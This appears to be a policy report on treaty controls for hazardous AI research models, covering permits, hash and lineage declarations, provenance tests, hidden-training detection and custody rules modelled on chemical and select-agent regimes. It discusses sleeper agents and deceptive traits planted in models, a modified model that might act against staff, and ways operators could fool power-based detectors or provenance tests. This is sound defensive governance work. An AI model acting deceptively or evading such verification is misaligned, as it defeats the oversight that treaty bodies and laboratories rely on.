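Capability matters most, but unlike the weight of sarin stocks, it can't be added up across models. Two moderately dangerous models don't make one very dangerous model unless somebody manages to merge them, so a national ceiling on total capability would make little sense. A permit's conditions should depend on the most dangerous model in the facility.

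A limit on attached computing power is the closest match to the limit on vessels. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 140-gigabyte model needs two, and a room with 16 chips can run at most eight copies at once. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would raise that to about 32, so the permit would have to specify the version of the model as well as the chips. The cap would help if a model misbehaved inside the facility, because fewer copies could act together. It wouldn't limit a thief, who would run the stolen model on other chips. It also wouldn't stop the laboratory from making new models, because 16 chips are more than enough for most fine-tuning.

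For AI models, no single measure can replace the kilogram. It is probably best to grade each model by its capability and use the grade to set how many sites may hold it, how many people may access its weights and how many chips the room may contain. A cap on uplift-tuning projects per year would be the counterpart to the yearly one-tonne limit. A laboratory that deletes each uplift-tuned model before making another never holds more than one, but it keeps what it learned from each. The cap would restrict that learning more directly than any limit on what the laboratory holds.

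### One site per state or one per parent

Inspectors would gain most from a rule of one site per state. If 300 laboratories held permits instead, and the treaty body inspected them as often and as thoroughly as the OPCW inspects Schedule 1 facilities, it would need about 2,400 inspector-days a year. That is more than the 2,223 the OPCW used for all 200 of its industry inspections in 2024.

Universities and small groups would lose most under a strict one-site rule. FAR.AI stripped the safeguards from open models outside any government facility, and the rule would have sent that work to a national institute with its own priorities and a waiting list. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by also permitting research sites and small laboratories, and an AI treaty would need a similar provision.

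The rule of one site per state works even less well for the most dangerous models. Several of the companies that own the leading closed models are in the United States. The rule would make each of them send a copy of its helpful-only model to the same government building while keeping the original. Each model would then be at two sites instead of one, and the shared building would be a very attractive target for thieves.

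It would be safer to allow one site per secret parent model, usually the developer's own, and do the hazardous work there. A state could add one independent site to check the developers' claims, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a separate protective facility. Outside researchers could work through the host's machines, and many would never need the weights.

This arrangement gives the hosts a lot of power. A company could admit friendly researchers and turn away its critics, and a government could do the same at the national site. The permit could require the host to accept some outside projects picked by the treaty body. Countries without a leading developer would still have to send researchers abroad or borrow a model under the treaty's transfer rules.

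### A permit for one institute

Suppose a national AI safety institute with 60 research staff holds four kinds of artifact under a permit. The numbers in the permit are invented to show how its limits could work together.

| Artifact | Place | People who can copy the weights | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of a closed frontier model, on loan from its developer | Sealed room, 32 chips, no outside connection | 5 | Testing for dangerous abilities |
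| Uplift-tuned version of a large open model | Separate locked room, 16 chips | 10 | Comparison with newer models |
| 20 sleeper agents built on a public 70-billion-parameter model, which print a harmless phrase when triggered | Any institute server | All 60 | Any safety research |
| The 56 AuditBench models | Anywhere | Anyone | No permit needed |

The 32-chip limit depends on the size of the borrowed model. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes and needs at least 25 chips, so the room can run one copy but not two. At 4 bits each, the model would take up 500 gigabytes and several copies would fit, so the permit would forbid compressed versions in that room.

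The uplift-tuned model gets looser terms because a well-funded attacker could build something similar from its public parent model. Its training recipe should stay in the locked room too, because it would save that attacker most of the work. The sleeper agents need almost no protection, because their parent model is public and their planted behaviour is harmless.

Suppose the director wants to plant a deceptive trait in the borrowed model. The modified model and any adapter the researchers trained would have to stay in the sealed room with the original. The modified model would also be the first one there that might act against the staff. The institute would have to amend its permit and explain why a harmless trait wouldn't do. If the institute had put all its models on one network, the sealed-room rules would have to cover the whole network, which is a good reason to use separate networks.

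A 180-day wait for that amendment would be too long when some experiments may take only a day. Under the chemical rule, the 180 days apply to new facilities and to changes in their technical description, not to every experiment. An AI treaty could keep the long notice for buildings and computing equipment and require a few weeks' notice for a new study that uses them. A study that plants a deceptive trait in a facility's strongest model might need longer notice.

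The facility agreement would have to settle what inspectors may do with the models. Chemical inspectors can take samples, but they mostly read records and look at equipment. Only six of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling and analysis, and none did in 2021 or 2022. AI inspectors should test models more often, because running prompts takes little effort and records can't show whether a file matches its description. The tests should run on the facility's own machines, because an inspector who took a copy away would create another site holding the model. Letting inspectors read the weights would also increase the number of people able to leak them.

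### What the 100-gram exemption should become

The exemption reduces paperwork but leaves some danger, since 100 grams of a nerve agent contains many lethal doses. An AI treaty could copy it by exempting any laboratory that uses less than a set amount of computing power, but most research models would fall below that threshold, as they do under the MIRI draft.

A computing threshold would also get looser every year without anyone changing it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. If that trend continued for two years, an exemption of 10²² FLOP would be enough to train an AI that takes 9 × 10²² FLOP to train now.

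A better exemption would depend on the parent model. A laboratory could work freely with any derivative of a public model as long as the parent stayed below a set level of capability and the project involved no uplift tuning, since an attacker would gain little by stealing the result. The level has to be absolute. If the rule only required that a model be no more dangerous than what was already public, the exemption would grow with each release, which is the gradual increase that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

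An AI exemption would have to cover protective work, which the chemical exemption leaves out. Most safety research exists to protect people from AI, so copying the chemical wording would exclude the laboratories that most need the exemption.

Exempt laboratories could still answer to their own governments, as Britain's small producers do. Some British exemptions depend on the form of the chemical. The UK National Authority (2025) may exempt the poison ricin when it is irreversibly bound to test plates coated with up to 100 micrograms. An AI authority could similarly exempt a model with a planted trigger if the trigger produces only a harmless phrase.

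Models will lose their exemption when evidence shows that a parent model is more dangerous than people thought, and laboratories will need time to adjust. The chemical convention faced a similar problem when its members added new chemicals to Schedule 1 with effect from 7 June 2020. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states had until 2 October to declare any undeclared facility already working on those chemicals if the work was to continue into 2021. They then had to conclude a facility agreement as soon as possible. A grace period of about four months would suit AI laboratories too, though a model found to be very dangerous should go into a locked room at once.

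### Detecting work beyond the permit

Inspections alone would catch very little. Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice before they land in the country for a Schedule 1 inspection, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UKNA, the British authority that escorts them. A chemical plant would struggle to remove all its residues and equipment in that time, but a laboratory could move a model to another building and overwrite the original in minutes.

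Instruments that run between visits therefore matter more for AI than for chemicals. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor on the power supply of one AI chip and recorded it while the chip was idle, answering requests or training a small model. A detector that had learned only the permitted work, which excluded training, caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared tasks, the shortest about five seconds long. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on honest reference recordings, because an operator who trains a model while the inspectors record the permitted work can leave the detector unable to recognize training, without setting off any alarm.

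The sensor can distinguish training from other work, but the experiment didn't test whether it could distinguish an approved fine-tuning run from an unapproved one. It therefore suits the sealed room in the example, where the original permit allows only testing and any training would be a violation. A laboratory with permission to fine-tune could confine training to a few named machines or to agreed hours, and use sensors to detect training on other machines or at other times. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on large clusters or against an operator who adapts to the detector.

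Power readings for a whole building are less suited to research models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. The method targets large runs, and a fine-tuning run that finishes in five minutes would produce only one observation.

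An inspector could also check an operator's compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, in which the operator adds up all its declared and verified work and compares the total with what its chips could have done. A large gap suggests hidden work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verifiable receipts for each workload, which would make the total easier to trust. One weakness is that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might use 1.5 × 10²⁵.

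Fine-tuning uses far too little compute for this method to detect. Sixteen chips running for a year provide about 140,000 chip-hours, and the deceptive-conversation run takes about 1.2. A 1% error in the accounts could hide more than 1,100 such runs.

The laboratory could also do the extra work somewhere else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden computing clusters through inspections, suppliers' records and satellite images, and notes that they are harder to find when AI development is spread over many small clusters. Sixteen chips would fit in a single equipment rack, which satellites wouldn't detect. Scher and colleagues would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers, partly because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the research they want to restrict. Many more people can fine-tune an existing model, so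 interviews and whistleblowers would mostly lose that advantage here.

As a last resort against suspected secret sites, any member of the chemical convention can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice. No state had ever used this power when the British authority wrote its guide, and the OPCW received no requests in 2024. An AI treaty should include the power but shouldn't count on governments to use it over a single fine-tuned model.

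Unapproved derivatives are easier to detect when the parent model's weights are secret. Nobody can fine-tune the parent without access to it, so the facility can log every time a person or program reads its weights, and inspectors can match each entry to an approved study. The log would have to be kept on a machine that the research staff can't alter. Access to an open parent can't be logged this way, so a laboratory that made an unapproved derivative of one would probably not be caught unless a staff member reported it or an inspector happened to find the file.

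## How to declare a model by hash, lineage and purpose

A permit for one uplift-tuned model in one locked room is of little use unless an inspector can tell that model from every other file in the building, so the treaty body needs a written declaration of each model. No treaty requires one today, so the form below is inferred from the chemical convention's declarations and the records that software publishers keep. It describes the uplift-tuned model from the invented example of the national institute.

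| Field | Invented entry | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One value covering every file in the model | Recompute it on the institute's machines |
| Parent | Name and hash of a public model | Compare the two sets of weights |
| Data and method | Hashes of a set of 40,000 specialist questions and of the training script | Read both on site, or repeat the run |
| Purpose | Measure how far an attacker could improve the parent at biology | Compare the study plan with the query logs and results |
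| Hazard class | Uplift-tuned, obeys whoever runs it | Test it on site |
| Custodian | The head of secure computing, with a list of the ten people who can copy the weights | Access logs and interviews |
| Copies | Two named drives and the 16 chips in the room | Look at the drives and chips |
| End date | 30 June 2027 | Come back after that date |

Like the permit, the copies entry lists where copies are held instead of how many there are. The purpose entry has to be specific enough for inspectors to test. It should name the research question and explain why a harmless substitute wouldn't answer it. "Safety research" is too vague because it would fit almost any model.

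The data and method entry could itself do harm. If it has enough detail for someone to repeat the study, it has enough for someone to copy the model, and if the parent model is public, they wouldn't need to steal the weights. Declaring hashes of the dataset and script instead avoids most of this risk. The files stay inside the facility, where inspectors read them and confirm that they match the declaration. The chemical convention also varies the detail it requires. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the single small-scale facility and the protective facility must declare the methods they used to make a Schedule 1 chemical, but research and medical sites need not.

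### What a hash proves

The usual hash function, SHA-256, reads a file in blocks of 64 bytes. It keeps a running value of 256 bits and mixes each block into it through 64 rounds of simple arithmetic. The value after the last block is the hash, which people write as 64 letters and digits. A 140-gigabyte model has about 2.2 billion blocks, and a processor that handles a gigabyte a second hashes it in about 140 seconds.

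Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. There are around 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has published a way to make two different files with the same hash. If the hashes match, the inspector's file is an exact copy of the declared one.

That holds only if the inspector has the right hash to compare against. *Caleta* (2026) describes a tool for running language models on one's own computer. The tool checks each file against a manifest (a list of files and their hashes), and the paper warns that the check's security depends on where the expected hash came from. A laboratory that supplies the file and the manifest together can make any file match. The treaty body should therefore keep its own copy of each hash from the day of the declaration.

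A matching hash also doesn't show that the declaration is accurate or complete. The laboratory may have declared a weak decoy under the dangerous model's description. It may have a second copy in another building, or a variant trained for one more day, and neither would change the hash of the declared file.

Saving the same weights in another file format or rounding them also changes the hash, so a mismatch can be harmless. An inspector could round the declared model the same way and check whether the result matches the laboratory's smaller file, but this is difficult in practice. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded collections of rounded models in the popular GGUF format on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. Nineteen named the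 version of the rounding software, but none gave the compiler and the processor settings, which affect how the computer rounds intermediate results.

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four collections that did publish their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. After working out two missing details, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a single compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text.

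A treaty could require that setting for any rounded copy of a declared model, along with a record of the other inputs. Otherwise two copies made without tampering may differ, and such differences can hide tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary variation, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical check altogether. Rebuilding the rounded copy can't expose a model that someone trained to misbehave only after rounding, because the rounding itself was not tampered with.

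### Keeping a record of descent

Software publishers already sign manifests. Sigstore, a free signing service, and NVIDIA's model catalogue do this for AI models, so anyone can confirm who issued a file. A signature doesn't show which model the file was derived from, but a proposed internet standard that Liu and Tsai describe records the hash of the original weights beside the hash of a copy with rounded weights.

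A declaration can extend this to a whole family of models. Each entry includes the hash of its parent's entry, and the treaty body computes:

entry hash = H(model hash, parent's entry hash, data hash, method hash)

Suppose a university declares a public parent model, then a deceptive model made from it, then a 4-bit copy of the deceptive model. If someone later edits the second entry to remove the description of the trigger, that entry will no longer match the hash recorded in the third entry, which reveals the edit. For a merged model, the entry would include a hash for each parent. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes a similar chain for commercial models, in which every derivative is cryptographically tied to the verified state of the model before it.

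The chain should link each adapter to its parent in the same way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current signing systems handle such pairs badly and make holders rehash the whole model after a small update. For a research laboratory, this is more an inconvenience than an obstacle, since hashing the 560 checkpoints in the earlier example, at 140 gigabytes each, would take about 22 hours.

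The chain proves that nobody has rewritten the record, but not that the first entry was true or that the laboratory recorded every model it made. Many chains would also have to start partway through a model's lineage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

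If the records are missing or doubtful, the weights can provide evidence of a model's lineage. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative stays far closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool measures how closely matching samples of two models' weights align, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

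Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, subtract a pattern that training produces in every model of this general design, then compare what remains. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how probable the observed similarity would be if the two models had started from separate random weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, don't need the weights. They send both models random prompts, count how often they choose the same next token, and check whether this happens more often than it does with a set of unrelated models.

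| Test | Access needed | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model | 13 models with known parents, 107 unrelated pairs | 13 parents found, no false matches |
| Thakur and Khoury | All the weights of both models, which must have the same shape | 97 pairs of small models, 10 public models | Related pairs always scored higher than unrelated ones |
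| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | The weights of both models | 210 pairs from 21 open models | All related pairs found |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to prompts | Over 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters | 80–90% of derivatives found, 5–10% of matches wrong |

The perfect scores come from small samples. If errors were independent, a test that missed one derivative in five could plausibly still find 13 parents out of 13, and a test with a false alarm rate of nearly 3% could plausibly produce no false matches in 107. Such a false alarm rate matters when real derivatives are rare. Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 models, ten of which descend from a stolen parent, with a test that catches 90% of derivatives and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The test would flag nine of the ten derivatives and about 30 unrelated models.

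Bin Adil and Aamir describe a case in which a similarity score alone started a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from its rival Alibaba. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, somebody took the analysis down, and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. A treaty body would face the same argument between governments, so it should publish its method and its scores for unrelated models before it accuses anyone. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most existing tests rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds with no rigorous error guarantee.

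Thakur and Khoury's method calls two models related if the pair scores higher than every comparison with an independently trained model. With *n* such models, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so getting it down to 1% takes 99 separately trained models of the same shape. For a secret frontier model, there may not be even one to compare against.

Many of the models in this report are light fine-tunes, which can be hard to tell from compressed copies of their parents. Bin Adil and Aamir report that at 4 bits the noise from rounding is about as large as the effect of light fine-tuning, and their tool can't separate the two. It also labelled a lightly tuned public model as a rounded copy, because the model scored 0.9998 against its parent. An inspector could correctly identify the parent of an unlisted file and still not know whether the file was a permitted compressed copy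 or an undeclared sleeper agent.

Most of these tests hold up fairly well against ordinary changes. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a coarse measure of shared ancestry stayed at 0.999 or higher after rounding, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging, while a finer measure dropped when the weights were rounded to 4 bits. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that some older weight-based fingerprints weakened after extensive fine-tuning, though the score for its own fingerprint stayed close to 1.

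Deliberate disguise is harder to handle. An owner can shuffle a model's internal units without changing any of its answers, which defeats the simpler comparisons but not Thakur and Khoury's. Nikolić and colleagues don't consider opponents who know the test and adjust their model to beat it. Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the weights, so these tests can't detect it. Thakur and Khoury's score is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used to distinguish a parent from its child. Dated declarations would settle which is the parent more easily than any statistical test.

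### Committing to a record now and revealing it later

A government may accept that it has to declare a model but not want rivals to read the declaration yet, perhaps because it names a weakness in a product that millions of people use. A cryptographic commitment lets it fix the contents now and show them later. The institute writes the declaration, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and sends the treaty body only the hash. Later it hands over the declaration and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the declaration hasn't changed.

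The random number matters because the form has few plausible entries. Without it, a rival could fill in a million likely versions, hash them all in about a second and look for a match. Adding 256 random bits makes this kind of guessing infeasible.

The idea comes from nuclear arms control. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) wanted to encourage states that won't reveal their warhead inventories to commit to them early. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) works through an example in which North Korea would commit to a complete list of sites and assets at the start, then reveal the list one part at a time as inspections and diplomacy advanced. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggests something similar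 in its *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) for a state that wants to show that some of its missile silos are empty. The state would use a public source of random numbers to pick which silos to show.

Random selection would suit AI models as well. A state with 1,000 sealed declarations can arrange their hashes in a tree, hashing them together in pairs until one value is left, and publish that value. To open one declaration, the state reveals it along with ten other hashes, which prove that the declaration was in the tree and reveal nothing about the rest. If 20 of the 1,000 are false and the treaty body opens 50 at random, it has almost a two-in-three chance of picking at least one false declaration, though its inspectors would still have to recognise it as false.

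A state can seal a false declaration, so the commitment only stops it from changing the declaration later. A state could also seal two contradictory declarations of one model and later open whichever suited it. Numbering the entries and requiring the state to open all of them by a fixed date would prevent that. The main benefit of sealing is that if a model is found that isn't on the sealed list, the state can't claim to have declared it already.

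### How often to declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to make two declarations a year about Schedule 1 facilities. They declare planned activities at least 90 days before the year begins and report past activities no later than 90 days after it ends. For work in 2026, the plan was due by 3 October 2025 and the report is due by 31 March 2027.

The plan lists each chemical the facility expects to make, the amount and the purpose. The report covers what the facility made and from which precursors, what it used up, what it received or sent elsewhere in the country, its stock at the end of the year and its largest stock at any time during the year. Because the largest stock must be reported, a facility can't build up a large stock in June, clear it by December and leave it out of the report.

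Most of these entries have an AI equivalent. The chemical's registry number corresponds to the hash, and its precursors to the parent model and the data. Instead of the largest stock, a laboratory would list every model that existed during the year, including those it had deleted. The timetable suits models badly, though. A model made in the first week of January 2026 could stay out of the reports for almost 15 months, and a study that takes a day would rarely appear in a plan written the previous autumn. It would be better for laboratories to send the treaty body a hash and a short entry within days of making a hazardous model, and to keep the yearly report as a check on those entries.

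The Biological Weapons Convention has a looser system. At a 1986 review conference, its members agreed to exchange yearly forms, known as confidence-building measures, on relevant laboratories and activities. The forms cover the previous calendar year and are due by 15 April, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, which adds that a late form is much better than none.

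Many states send no return. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by 11 August 2025. The 2024 figure was the highest so far, after years of slow growth, but was only about 60% of the 189 members the convention had by August 2025. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, and says many are closed to the public.

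Nobody uses the forms to judge compliance, because they don't hold enough detail. Adding detail might reduce the number of returns, and simplifying the forms would make each return less useful. Members have argued over this for years but haven't changed the forms since 2011, and it was among the topics for a working group that met again in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Japan has promoted a compromise in which states start with the forms they can fill in and add the others later.

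An AI treaty could borrow that for countries with little AI research, but the hash, parent model, hazard class and custodian should be compulsory from the start. CBW Events notes that filling in the biological forms also helps governments domestically, because ministries have to find out what laboratories under their control are doing. Few governments today could list the AI model organisms in their own universities.

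### Finding a model that nobody declared

The measures described so far help only with declared models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that states obey limits on AI research, and several could reveal an undeclared model. Scher had research on better algorithms in mind, so applying these methods to hazardous research models is an inference.

Re-running declared work is the most promising check at a facility that cooperates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and that a verifier repeat some of the entries in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier can repeat only a small part of a huge training run, but can repeat all of a fine-tuning run that took an hour or so on one chip. The verifier would use the declared parent, data and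 script, then compare the result with the declared model. The two will rarely match exactly, so a small deliberate change could go unnoticed, as it can with rounded files. A larger limitation is that the verifier can only repeat work that appears in the register.

The other methods are for finding what was left off the register. Scher suggests having an AI system read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, which would protect commercial secrets. He also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden work is going on, though he expects that to fail against a competent adversary. The chemical convention already lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. For whistleblowers, Scher points to the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over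 $2 billion since 2010. A share of the fine for one undeclared adapter might be very small, so a treaty would need a fixed reward.

Published research may be the easiest place to look for undeclared models. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Safety researchers generally want to publish, and a paper about a deceptive model that appears in no declaration is an obvious lead. Inspectors could also scan public model collections. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model, so scanning the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take one machine 11 years, or a hundred machines about 40 days. The scan would show which models descend from a declared parent, but not which of them are dangerous.

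Nearly all of this would miss small fine-tuning runs done in private. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, which found that about half needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. He calls that amount of computing "effectively undetectable". The deceptive-conversation run described earlier needs less than 1/200 of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers exempting data centres with few AI chips from monitoring, but warns that many small ones could be combined for a large run.

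Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, but he also sees particular value in reviewing training in large, monitored data centres. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a covert team eventually needs big clusters, where inspectors could recognise its new methods. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model never needs a big cluster, because the work can be finished on the few chips where it began, and the methods are ones that everybody already uses.

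Scher's other checks have similar gaps. Testing models for unexplained gains in ability would miss a planted trait that adds no ability. Interviews and whistleblowers depend on other people knowing about the work, but one person can fine-tune a model alone. AI agents may soon let one person run larger projects alone too, since Scher expects them to eventually do most AI research.

A laboratory that discovers an old, unlisted model on a server should be able to declare it late without a penalty, provided nobody has misused it. An authority will rarely find such a model by itself, and if declaring it late brings the same sanction as being caught, the laboratory has good reason to delete the file and say nothing.

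## How to register, guard and count the models held

A declaration describes a laboratory's models on the day somebody files it, but within weeks people will have joined and left, made backups and moved files between servers. The United States has dealt with the same problem for dangerous germs and toxins since 2003. Its main rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), legally bind laboratories that hold "select agents" such as Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. Nobody has applied them to AI models, so what follows about model files is an inference.

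### Registering the laboratory and its people

A laboratory needs a registration certificate before it may possess a select agent. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers one physical location, named agents and specified activities. The laboratory must get approval before it changes any of them. The Federal Select Agent Program's report on 2024, the latest full year available, records 960 approved amendments for 230 registered organisations. Of these amendments, 551 changed the description of a project. An AI authority should expect amendment requests at a similar rate, because safety researchers change their plans at least as often.

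Each laboratory appoints a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules. The official must be physically present at the site, and if they leave, the laboratory may keep working with its agents only if it appoints another approved official. The equivalent for model files is a custodian who can immediately revoke every password and shut down the machines. A professor who rents servers can shut them down but can't supervise the cloud company's administrators or its backups, so the company would need a custodian too.

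Everyone with access must also pass a government security check. In practice, the FBI searches electronic records. At the end of 2024 the programme had 8,902 approved people. During that year the FBI identified 18 applicants as barred, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of criminal convictions. A records search can't identify someone who has a clean record but will later steal. The immigration ground would also be awkward to copy into a treaty covering laboratories in many countries.

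The Code of Federal Regulations has a definition of access to select agents that is worth copying. It covers anyone who possesses an agent or has "the ability to gain possession" of it. Applied to models, that would include the person who runs the backups and anyone who can reset a researcher's password. In a select-agent laboratory, unapproved cleaners and repair staff who could reach an agent must be escorted continuously. An unapproved engineer who comes to replace a failed drive should be escorted in the same way.

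### The stricter tier

The most dangerous agents belong to Tier 1, and 119 of the 230 organisations were registered for at least one of them in 2024. These organisations must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. An intruder must face at least three barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold until they do. Smallpox has further rules, including a perimeter fence, guards on duty at all times and a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

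The 15-minute rule treats security as a race between the thief and the response, and model files need the same race run on different terms. A 10-gigabit connection moves a 140-gigabyte model in about two minutes, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. A laboratory can slow the thief down by limiting how much data may leave the building. With the outgoing connection capped at one megabit per second, the time is:

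(140 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits) ÷ (10⁶ bits per second) = 1.12 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 13 days

Rounding the weights to 4 bits first would cut this to just over three days, still long enough for somebody to notice. The cap would barely affect researchers who send prompts and read answers, because one megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second. But it would do little to protect the adapters and training data used to make these models. A half-gigabyte adapter would get out in a little over an hour, and a 40-megabyte training dataset in about five minutes.

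### Experiments that need approval first

The programme requires prior approval for three kinds of experiment because their results are dangerous, such as giving a germ resistance to a drug that doctors rely on. In 2024 it received only two requests, both to make versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. A short list like this creates little paperwork. A list for AI could start with uplift tuning of a closed frontier model and planting deception in the strongest model a facility holds.

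The restriction covers possessing the products of such an experiment as well as conducting it. A treaty should cover both, because otherwise a laboratory could avoid needing approval by having a partner do the training. It would also need an exception for accidents, such as when planting one small fault makes a model broadly misaligned.

The programme has looser rules for weakened germs. A laboratory can request an exemption for a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, but the exemption ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. The same rule would suit sleeper agents that print a harmless phrase when triggered. A laboratory that retrained one to write exploitable code would have to register it.

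### The forgotten smallpox vials

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland because the laboratory was moving. The scientist found 12 ownerless cardboard boxes on a shelf in the back corner. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of them labeled variola, the virus that causes smallpox. According to Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, those six did contain the virus. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, it had recommended that only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, keep the virus.

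The history in FDA (2016), the agency's own review, is mostly a series of missed chances to find the vials. Their labels dated from about 1946 to 1964, but the building dates from 1968, so somebody must have brought them from elsewhere. The unit that occupied the building moved from NIH to the FDA in 1972. The scientist who found the boxes had used the room since 1992 and remembered that it wasn't empty then. No single person was responsible for the room. The FDA made no complete inventory when smallpox was eradicated, or when the select-agent programme began in 2003.

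The response was also poor. The scientist found the vials at about 12:30, but NIH's Responsible Official didn't hear about them until about 5:30. A manager then put the boxes into a larger cardboard box and carried it by hand to another building, against the packaging guidelines.

An ordinary audit would not have found the vials, because it checks only that each item in the inventory is in the freezer. A lab can pass such an audit every year while an unlisted box sits on the next shelf. To find that box, the auditor also has to check that everything on the shelves is in the inventory. Current regulations require a full audit when a collection moves, when the lead scientist on a project arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. These audits cover known collections, so they could still miss a box that belongs to nobody.

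Such boxes are fairly common. According to a CDC proposal in the Federal Register (2024), organisations have discovered agents they weren't registered to hold at least 100 times since 2003. Many of the agents were left over from the research of people who had since left, and some had labels with obsolete names. The CDC proposed an explicit duty to report these discoveries immediately, on a new form. In August 2026 the section it wanted to amend still didn't contain this duty.

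AI laboratories are likely to have the same trouble. A doctoral student, for example, may leave old checkpoints in a personal cloud account. The FDA now requires departing scientists to transfer or destroy their hazardous materials, and it makes one named person responsible for each storage unit. Both rules would work for models with little change. Before a researcher leaves, a custodian could go through their drives and accounts with them and give each model a new owner.

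Files are also much easier to search exhaustively than shelves. Suppose a laboratory has two petabytes of storage, enough for about 14,000 models of 140 gigabytes. At a gigabyte a second, one processor would need 23 days to hash everything, and 20 processors would need little more than a day. The custodian then compares the results with the declared hashes. A rounded or edited copy won't match any of them, but the search is meant to find unexplained files of that size. The search can't identify a model inside an encrypted archive, and it won't cover a portable drive in somebody's desk.

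### Reporting thefts, losses and releases

A laboratory must report the theft or loss of a select agent immediately, even if it later recovers the agent, and send a written form within seven days. The same timetable applies when an agent escapes its primary containment barriers or a worker is exposed to it.

In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft and nine of loss. The laboratory recovered one of the lost agents, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as someone using up a sample without updating the inventory. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, 190 of them from unregistered organisations, such as clinical laboratories that had handled an infected sample without knowing what it was. After these releases, 945 people received health checks or treatment. None of the releases made anyone ill.

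A report of no thefts would mean much less for AI models than for physical materials, because a thief can copy a file without removing it. The duty to report should start when the access log shows that someone read the weights without an approved reason, or when a password or drive that could give access to them goes missing. The select-agent rules require staff to tell their Responsible Official about a lost computer or drive if the information on it could help someone reach an agent. An AI treaty should require the laboratory to pass such a warning to the authority.

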